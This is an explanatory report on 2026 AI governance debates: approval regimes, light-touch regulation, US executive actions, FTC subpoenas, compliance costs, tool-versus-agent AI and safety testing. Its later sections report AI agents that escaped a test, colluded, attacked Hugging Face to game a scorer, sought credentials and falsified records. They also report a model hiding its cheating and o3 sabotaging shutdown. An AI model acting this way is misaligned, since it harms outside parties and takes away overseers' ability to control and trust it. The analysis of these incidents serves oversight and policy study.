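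The denial and the report are largely compatible. Amodei described his own view, while the report's most striking claim was about some of his employees. Readers cannot check that claim because its sources are anonymous. The remark about life-critical cases fits a limited handover by consent. The economy he described in 2024, though only as a possibility, is harder to reconcile with his reply, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. In *Being Against Handoverism* (thezvi), Mowshowitz judges that Amodei has consistently and publicly called for democratic control, but wonders what that would mean in practice.

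All three companies had something to gain from the argument. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and can present themselves as defenders of human control. Anthropic had just gone public, and its share price fell below its first-day level on the day Amodei replied, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

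Amodei's main defence was to separate governing from doing tasks. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is often good for AI to drive cars, design drugs or write software from start to finish. He would set limits where AI builds its own successors, where people lose jobs too quickly to adapt, and where nobody can tell whether an AI system's safety research is trustworthy. Ball's example shows why governing and doing tasks may be hard to separate. Each company automates only its own tasks, and nobody votes to let AI govern, yet people end up with little power over the economy. A law that protected only elections and public offices would not prevent this, so legislators would also have to decide which business decisions a person must make.

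Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a workable plan. Boaz Barak of OpenAI would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones from getting ahead. This would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that every alternative to a handover is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Others hope to keep AI a tool by design.

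## The case for light-touch regulation, and what tight rules would cost

Most supporters of light-touch regulation, like supporters of tight regulation, want people to stay in charge of AI. But they think an authority that approved models in advance would delay useful products and still miss many harms.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity spread through factories, with people and institutions adapting along the way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

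### Regulating uses instead of models

A single model can screen job applicants, read scanned forms and help a chemist plan an experiment. The harms from these uses have little in common, and different laws already deal with them. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether a manager or a program rejected the applicant, and a medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a new AI authority would.

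Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* (2026), doubts that one licensing body could manage such a broad range of risks, and he thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a basic technology. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even rules on how AI is used can be too coarse. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" would treat software that refuses claims the same as software that only converts paperwork into text.

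Rules on uses miss criminals, and they also do little about a model that escapes before anyone has put it to use. That danger has led some sceptics of regulation to accept some rules on developers. Ben Lorica, who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow, would normally apply existing law sector by sector and puts a low probability on catastrophe. But in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he supports security requirements for the places where companies train models, compulsory reports of serious incidents with internal models, and real access for outside evaluators. He even finds short delays for safety testing reasonable. These measures make up most of what the American disclosure laws require and part of what an approval law would require.

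### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast it with nonproliferation, their term for policies that restrict who can get powerful AI, such as licensing and bans on open-weight models. Malicious developers would ignore the licensing rules. The knowledge needed to build capable models is also already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so a government would need increasingly harsh restrictions to get the same effect.

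Restriction could also make society more fragile. If most businesses rely on a few approved models, a single flaw exposes all those businesses, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. Also, only the staff of a few companies could study the models closely.

A government that wants resilience protects the targets of attack. It controls the materials and equipment that bioterrorists need regardless of where they get their instructions, and it helps software companies use AI to find their own flaws before attackers do. Unlike an approval law, these defences work against someone with a stolen model, a foreign model or no model at all.

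But defences take time to build. Developers and regulators took about eleven months to get from the genetic sequence of the Covid virus to an authorised vaccine, and that was exceptionally fast. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while most of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, but their advice depends on defenders keeping that advantage.

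### The defence of open weights

Resilience is also the main argument for publishing model weights. Open models let more people build defences, keep a few companies from dominating the market and allow outsiders to do safety research. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, similarly argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off bad actors. Meta also stood to gain, because free models weakened competitors that sold access to theirs. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

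Narayanan and Kapoor say that releasing model weights openly helps if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They cautiously recommend such releases for now, and want governments to be ready to change course. However, this policy is unusually hard to reverse, because nobody can recall published weights.

### Who has to justify the risk

Supporters of approval often multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do, as in the earlier example of a 0.5% chance of $10 trillion of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method for AI. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would happen. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. Astronomers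 faced a similar uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, an impact that further observations ruled out.

They conclude that governments should pay for research and collect evidence before restricting anyone. They think a liberal state should not justify limits on people's freedom with controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

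This is a good argument against false precision, but a legislature can't use it to decide what to do in the meantime. Allowing a release also imposes a risk on people who reasonably object to it. The principle is strongest against a long pause, which restricts a great deal on disputed grounds. It hardly applies to incident reports and whistleblower protection, which Narayanan and Kapoor support because those measures help whatever AI turns out to be.

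Events since 2025 have given their view mixed support. They expected organisations to trust AI with serious tasks only after it had proved reliable in minor ones. If a robot tried to steal paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, they argued, its makers would switch it off and redesign it. OpenAI did stop its agents in July 2026 and tighten its procedures, but the agents had broken out of a test, the stage at which developers are supposed to find such behaviour safely. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The reply's writer admits to the same wish.

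Ball concluded from Mythos that leaving AI alone is unlikely to work either. He wants national disclosure rules for the gravest risks, specialised government testing, and private organisations such as METR to check that a company's safeguards match its claims. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that nobody could block a model. Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, which would be among the companies inspected.

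### The Trump administration's voluntary system

The Trump administration briefly considered much stricter rules. In early May 2026, after the Mythos announcement, it called in the heads of the leading AI companies and, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, proposed mandatory vetting before release, modelled on the FDA's. Trump then cancelled the signing of a milder order at the last minute because he feared it would hurt the United States in its race with China. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for government review and the final one at most 30.

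Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. The order says that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also sets up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws and tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience policies of this kind.

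Outsiders cannot tell how well the reviews work. The White House finalised its testing framework by early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but companies don't have to disclose the results or even whether they took part. Semafor's *View* mildly defends the secrecy, arguing that the government has little to hide because nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the reviews mainly give it a head start on new hacking abilities. If so, the reviews give the public little assurance.

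The system may also be less voluntary than it looks. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that developers will feel obliged to take part, because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national-security scrutiny. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House had no specific authority to block Mythos when it intervened over access to the model, and quotes Ball calling the result an "informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A company in that position has no published threshold to meet and no decision to appeal, both of which a licensing statute would at least provide.

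On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks: controls on its models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond a test environment. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can pick a lenient one. The accord does say that the promises may eventually belong in law.

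### Attempts to override state law

The administration has also tried to stop states from writing stricter rules, reasoning that a company selling one model nationwide should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gives the example of state laws that make websites verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his warning that such conflicts hurt small businesses most.

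This argument is weak so far for frontier models, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois are largely the same. It would become stronger if states required different tests for the same model.

Congress has not accepted preempting state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of their broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

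Pressure against state AI laws has worked even though the legal theory behind it remains untested. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill much like California's SB 53, and it passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the administration then wrote to the state senate to oppose the bill, which died there. Fiefia has since won a senate seat and plans to try again.

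The November elections have probably ended any chance of a broad override of state laws in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. She may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. A federal minimum like this gives the public more protection but gives industry much less of the uniformity it wanted.

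### What the FTC can do without a new law

If existing law is enough, the FTC should be able to deal with incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face. In October 2026, Curi (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had confirmed this. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also intends to question executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents in their cybersecurity tests cause harm by hacking.

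The FTC can sue over deceptive or unfair practices. It would be deceptive for a company to tell customers its models were safer than it knew them to be. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The agency has used this power against companies with careless data security, and could plausibly extend it to companies with poorly sealed test environments. But it would have to show likely harm to consumers, and the July victim was a company.

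The remedies are also uncertain. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order requiring OpenAI to contain its agents "reasonably" could fail for the same reason. A more specific settlement could work well. FTC settlements on data security often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments, and similar terms would subject OpenAI and Anthropic to something close to the audits that Illinois will require. But such a settlement would bind only those two companies, and only after something had gone wrong. The subpoenas show that existing law can force a company to hand over records it would prefer to keep.

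### What compliance costs

Critics of regulation often cite large figures for its cost. The tech trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025 alone, so it is almost no use for judging what SB 53 costs a frontier developer.

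The European Commission published a narrower estimate in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. For a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, such as hiring software, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, which together come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. These are costs of regulating uses, the approach that light-touch supporters generally prefer. They fall on every company that builds such a system, whereas rules on frontier models apply to only a handful of developers.

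For those developers, the paperwork is probably affordable. Suppose compliance takes 100 full-time staff at $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion, so it would be a serious burden only for the smaller frontier company. Delay could cost far more. In the earlier example, a firm lost $10 billion of business by waiting three months, which is 200 times the annual cost of this compliance department.

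### Delay in medicine and nuclear power

Drug regulation provides the best evidence on how delay affects the public. After thalidomide, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law was responsible. It was probably not the only cause, since fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too. Examiners also have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them when a drug they approved harms patients but seldom when patients die waiting for an effective drug to be approved.

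A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew took at most about 56,000. On these figures, the FDA did better with more funding and deadlines, which is a good reason to give any AI authority both.

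The figures don't show that faster approval of AI would also be worth the risk. A bad drug injures only the patients who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it once they notice, but a model that helped someone start a pandemic might do most of its damage before anyone could react. The benefits of speed also differ, because a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, while a customer waiting for a new model can keep using the previous one.

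Nuclear power shows how much a society can lose when a safe technology becomes too expensive. American utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors and often burned coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, so each coal plant that ran in place of a reactor probably caused deaths.

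But regulation explains only part of the expense. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules accounted for only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. In South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly, construction costs fell. Rule changes were especially expensive when a plant was already half-built. An AI developer could face a similar problem if examiners announced a new requirement after it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Amodei's proposal to assess the risks before training might reduce that danger.

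### When a delay is worth it

A review is worth its delay if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits people lose while they wait. Let p be the probability of disaster, H the harm, r the fraction of the risk that the review removes, w the length of the wait in months, and B what society loses each month by not having the new model:

r × p × H > w × B

In the earlier example, the expected harm, p × H, was $50 billion. Suppose that each month of waiting costs society $5 billion. A one-month review is then worthwhile if it removes more than 10% of the risk, and a three-month review if it removes more than 30%. A one-year review is never worthwhile, because the wait would cost $60 billion, more than the expected harm. If the chance of disaster were 0.01%, the expected harm would be only $1 billion, and even a one-month review would cost more than the harm it could prevent.

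The formula is useful for comparing designs even though, as Narayanan and Kapoor would object, nobody knows p. Losses from waiting rise steadily, while examiners probably learn most in the first weeks, so short reviews with fixed deadlines are better than open-ended ones. A review that cannot detect danger (r = 0) does not justify even a day's delay.

### How much of the lead over China a review would use up

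The formula leaves out competition with China, which Trump gave as his reason for delaying his order. If Chinese companies overtake American ones while examiners work, the strongest models will come from developers outside American jurisdiction.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in hacking provides a rough measure of the lead, since the open-weight model behind it is Chinese. Companies in both countries may have stronger models that they have not released. If a delay held back American development by its full length, it would use up these shares of the lead:

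| Delay | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 7% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% |

A delay before release should do much less than this. While examiners study one model, its developer can use it internally and train the next one. Customers get every model a month late, but the company's research continues. The delay might even slow Chinese competitors, who cannot distil a model before it is on sale.

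Delays that stop research are more serious because they add up. If a company built three models a year and lost 30 days of research on each, it would fall back about three months every year. A lead of four to seven months would last 16 to 28 months if Chinese developers kept their pace. A law that required long waits before each training run would therefore need some agreement with China, or a larger lead, which export controls on chips are meant to provide.

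Since August 2023, companies in China that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical standard calls for testing a model's answers with at least 2,000 questions, many of them about politically forbidden content. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite these checks, which counts against the claim that any check before release would make America lose the race. But the checks mostly concern a chatbot's answers to the public, and they exempt models that a company uses only for its own research, so they are weak evidence of how much a thorough search for dangerous abilities would slow developers.

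### Coordination with China

Narrow agreements with China are possible. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The incident hotline that Amodei says the White House is working towards would also be fairly narrow, and would not require either side to slow down. After an attack like the one in July, the hotline could help each government find out whether the other had launched the attack or a company had lost control of its agents.

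In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published on 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, both belong to the G20, so the compact could include them. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

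In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. An agreement to do this would need inspectors who could tell whether a laboratory in the other country had slowed down. A hotline or a statement of principles would not give either government that assurance.

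## Whether advanced AI remains a tool

Product-safety law relies on products not resisting correction. An aircraft that fails an inspection, for example, stays on the ground until someone repairs it. Rules like those for aircraft and medicines may be enough for powerful AI if it stays correctable too. If it is not correctable, an order to stop a model could come too late or fail to work, and pause advocates have a stronger case for not building the model at all. Successionists see the same prospect as the arrival of a new kind of agent that might deserve a say of its own. Light-touch regulation also looks better if AI remains a tool, because existing law already covers much of what people do with tools.

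### Karnofsky's proposal

The argument over tools and agents took shape in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute had overlooked a safer way to build AI. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best serve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought very capable AI could work like this and probably would, since nearly all software did.

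Some people told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their competitors. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories. The remedy, he argued, was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is close to an argument for regulation.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, doubted that having an AI display a plan was as safe as it sounded. A system that searches through billions of options cannot show them all, so it has to select what to tell the user. If it selects explanations for their effect on people, it can mislead them even if nobody intended it to. If the system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, biologists might be unable to check the claim and would have to trust it. He also pointed out that a lot of software, such as a car's stability control, acts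 without waiting for the user's approval.

### The pressure to remove the human

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that tools would lose out to agents even if they were safer. One reason is speed. If a person's checks take up a share h of the time a job needs, then however fast the AI gets:

maximum speed-up = 1 / h

If human checks take up half the time a job requires, a faster AI can at most double the job's speed. If they take up a tenth, it can speed the job up at most tenfold. The better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by dropping the checks. Gwern gives the example of chess contests in which people teamed up with programs. At first the people chose most of the moves, but as the programs improved, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as a misclick.

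The other reason is that agents are likely to be more intelligent, because a system that can run experiments and choose its own data learns more from the same effort. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post, adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend that its owner run it as an agent, because it is the owner's most capable resource.

Both sides were partly right. The chatbots of 2022 were close to what Karnofsky had described, and they got most of their ability from predicting existing text, which counts against the claim that a system has to act in order to become intelligent. The economic argument has held up better. Customers wanted work done, not just described, so developers soon connected the same models to browsers and computers and trained them on long tasks. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contends that training models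 to be effective also makes them more driven. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025 that cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating.

A law could relieve the competitive pressure by making every company keep a person in charge, but approving each step would be slow. If an agent took 2,000 steps in a day and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the review would take nearly 17 hours. Reviewers would soon start approving steps without reading them. A workable law would therefore have to require human approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm, and someone would have to identify those in advance.

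### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replaces the two categories with three properties that a system can have to different degrees: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (competence at mental work). He considers systems with one of these properties the least worrying. Those with two are more useful and more dangerous, and take a lot of effort to manage. He would bar systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, at least until society knows how to build and govern them safely.

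His own examples of systems with a single property are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Applying his definitions to four other systems gives roughly this:

| | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Low | Low | Far above human, at chess only |
| Protein-folding model | Low | Low | Above human, at predicting protein shapes only |
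| Frontier chatbot | Low | High | High |
| Frontier coding agent | High | Fairly high | High |

Coding agents are the hard case for this scheme, because a company can move a chatbot towards the barred combination just by adding software and permissions. The scheme also doesn't define how much of any property counts as "high". Aguirre would enforce it partly through caps on computing power and partly through strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, which would give developers a reason to leave one out. More limited systems could be exempt from strict liability.

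Aguirre's scheme is better at identifying possible loss of control than misuse. A narrow program that designs poisons has only one of the properties, but it would be very dangerous if someone used it to do harm. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, accepts that a tool such as a chainsaw can be dangerous, and calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public.

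### Tegmark's definition

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) defines tool AI as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". AGI does not qualify for now, because nobody knows how to control it, so the FDA-style standards he proposes would keep it off the market. He wants these standards to be numerical, like the requirement that jet engines fail less than about once per million hours.

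*Engineering the future* also calls for a number and a reason to believe it. The reason could be a mathematical proof that a program has some property, for example that a person can always shut it down. When Aguirre wrote, engineers could produce such proofs for quite short programs and simple properties. A proof of safety also depends on how well safety is defined. Karnofsky had already raised this worry about the Singularity Institute's plans.

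Critics say Tegmark's definition of a tool as any AI that people can control assumes that the problem of control has been solved. Under that definition, "build only tools" means little more than "build safe AI", and engineers are no closer to knowing how. The definition also stretches the ordinary meaning of "tool", since an agent that worked alone for a month would count as one if its developer could show that it was controllable.

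The objection is fair if Tegmark's definition is meant as a research plan. It matters less for a law, which has to assign the burden of proof, and his definition assigns it to the developer. But Tegmark also promises that tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI, and the definition can't support that claim. If no capable agent could pass the test, his policy would amount to a pause on agents.

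### Bengio's Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues described Scientist AI, a proposed system that would be a tool by design. It would try to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. To remove the incentive to mislead that worried Yudkowsky, developers would not reward the system for how people reacted to its answers.

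The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next step would cause harm, and ordinary software would block the step if that chance was above a set limit.

Gwern's argument still applies to this design. A user could ask the system what an expert would do next, carry out the answer and ask again, and a few lines of code could automate the loop. The guardrail version assumes that other people will build agents, so its value depends on whether those people have to use it.

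In 2024 Bengio and colleagues derived upper limits on the risk of harm, which a guardrail could apply, under idealised assumptions and tested them in a small simulation. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the full Scientist AI system with about $30 million, far less than the cost of a single leading model. The public case for Scientist AI is still mainly theory and small experiments, so legislators can't yet rely on it to replace agents.

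### The July 2026 incident

The best evidence on how far present agents have moved from being tools comes from the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining it. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

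The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Each task told the agent to break into a program through one particular flaw, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead, and sought information about it at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The attack was pointless even as a way to pass the test, because the agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

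Sixty-six of the 100 also showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. This is a small-scale version of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, since access and resources are useful for almost any goal, including passing a test.

The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. In the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running unauthorised code until another agent told it to go ahead.

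The inquiry had significant limits. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators could not run the internal model. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The figures on motive come from this analysis, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

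The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to trace misbehaviour back to specific training runs. OpenAI has given a partial account, in which attempts to probe the test environment and to communicate without permission became more common over a training run that contributed to the internal model, and training then reinforced the probing. If that is right, OpenAI unintentionally taught the model some of the habits behind the attack.

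### How often agents obey

Most agents do roughly what people ask, or companies would not pay for them. Even in July, most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the message board, although some of them may have cheated on their own. A few that found it refused to take part. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. The agents tried hard to deceive the automated scorer but, as far as the investigators could tell, rarely thought about hiding from people.

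After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI has the most to gain from this result, but the result suggests that a model's behavior depends heavily on its setting.

A 2025 test by the nonprofit Palisade Research offers some direct evidence on whether models accept correction. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems, warned them that a shutdown was coming and told them to allow it. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models it tested complied every time, while OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 runs out of 100. Without the instruction to allow shutdown, o3 sabotaged it in 79 out of 100. Although the models are old and the setting was artificial, the results show that a clear instruction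 helps a lot but does not always work.

It may not be enough for agents to usually obey when a company runs huge numbers of them. Suppose that one run in ten would attack outside systems if there were no safeguards, and that safeguards cut this to one in a thousand. A company that ran a million agents a day would still average 1,000 attacks a day. Even at one in a million, it would have a 63% chance of at least one attack each day. The July agents also shared what they found, so a rare discovery by one quickly became available to hundreds.

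### What each side infers

People who favour product-style rules can treat the July breach as the operator's failure. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Recorded Future, which sells security services, blames OpenAI for not monitoring its agents properly. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it had improved that version with hindsight. On this reading, a regulator could have prevented the attack by requiring OpenAI to run monitors it already had.

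Pause advocates can reply that a tool would not have needed such close monitoring. The agents had clear instructions, recognised that they were breaking them and carried on. A more capable group might have disabled the monitors first. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Amodei concludes, more moderately, that companies should slow down. He writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so it would be a mistake to blame only OpenAI.

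The incident, in which AI agents spent days trying to cheat on a test, gives successionists less support. It shows that AI agents can organise themselves and even give up their own chance of success for the group, but not that they feel anything or that their aims are worth serving.

The two main readings are compatible. Better monitoring would probably have stopped these agents, and they needed it because their training had not made them reliably obedient. Proponents of the two readings disagree about whether monitoring will keep working as models improve, and one incident is not enough evidence to decide.

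### What a regulator would need to see

A regulator needs to know whether people can direct, correct and switch off a system, more than whether it has goals in some deeper sense. The most informative tests would put obedience in conflict with success. Examiners could give an agent an impossible task and an unauthorised way to appear to complete it, and see whether it reports that it cannot finish. They could order it to stop when it was close to succeeding, or let another agent urge it to carry on. The July agents failed the first of these tests. Nobody knows how they would have responded to a direct human order to stop, because OpenAI did not identify its agents as the source of the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

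Examiners would have to run these tests with many copies working at once, since agents that behave well alone may behave badly in a group. They would also need records that the agents could not alter. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, mostly in small and obvious trials.

A pass would apply to a model together with its safeguards and permissions. If ChatGPT's good behaviour depends on its instructions and filters, the same model may fail when run without them, which could happen inside the company or after someone steals a copy. Even a perfectly obedient open-weight model is a tool only for whoever is running a copy.

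## Whether testing can tell a safe model from a dangerous one

Approval laws, objection laws and conditional pauses all require someone to judge whether a model is dangerous. Examiners mainly use two kinds of test, and both are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### Ability and inclination

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do when people try hard to get the most out of it. Testers switch off its refusals, give it tools and ask for something harmful, as AISI does when it tells models to break into simulated networks. An alignment test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might set a task that the model can finish faster by breaking a rule, then see whether it does so and whether it lies about it. A model can alarm one group of testers and satisfy the other, since a skilled hacker might always wait for permission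 and a model that lies constantly might be too weak to be dangerous.

Testing can show that a model is able to write a working exploit, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions, and a more patient user may succeed later.

Good behaviour is just as hard to establish. If a model completes 1,000 trials without lying, testers can be 95% confident only that it lies less than about 0.3% of the time (3 divided by the number of trials), and even that limit holds only if the trials resemble real use.

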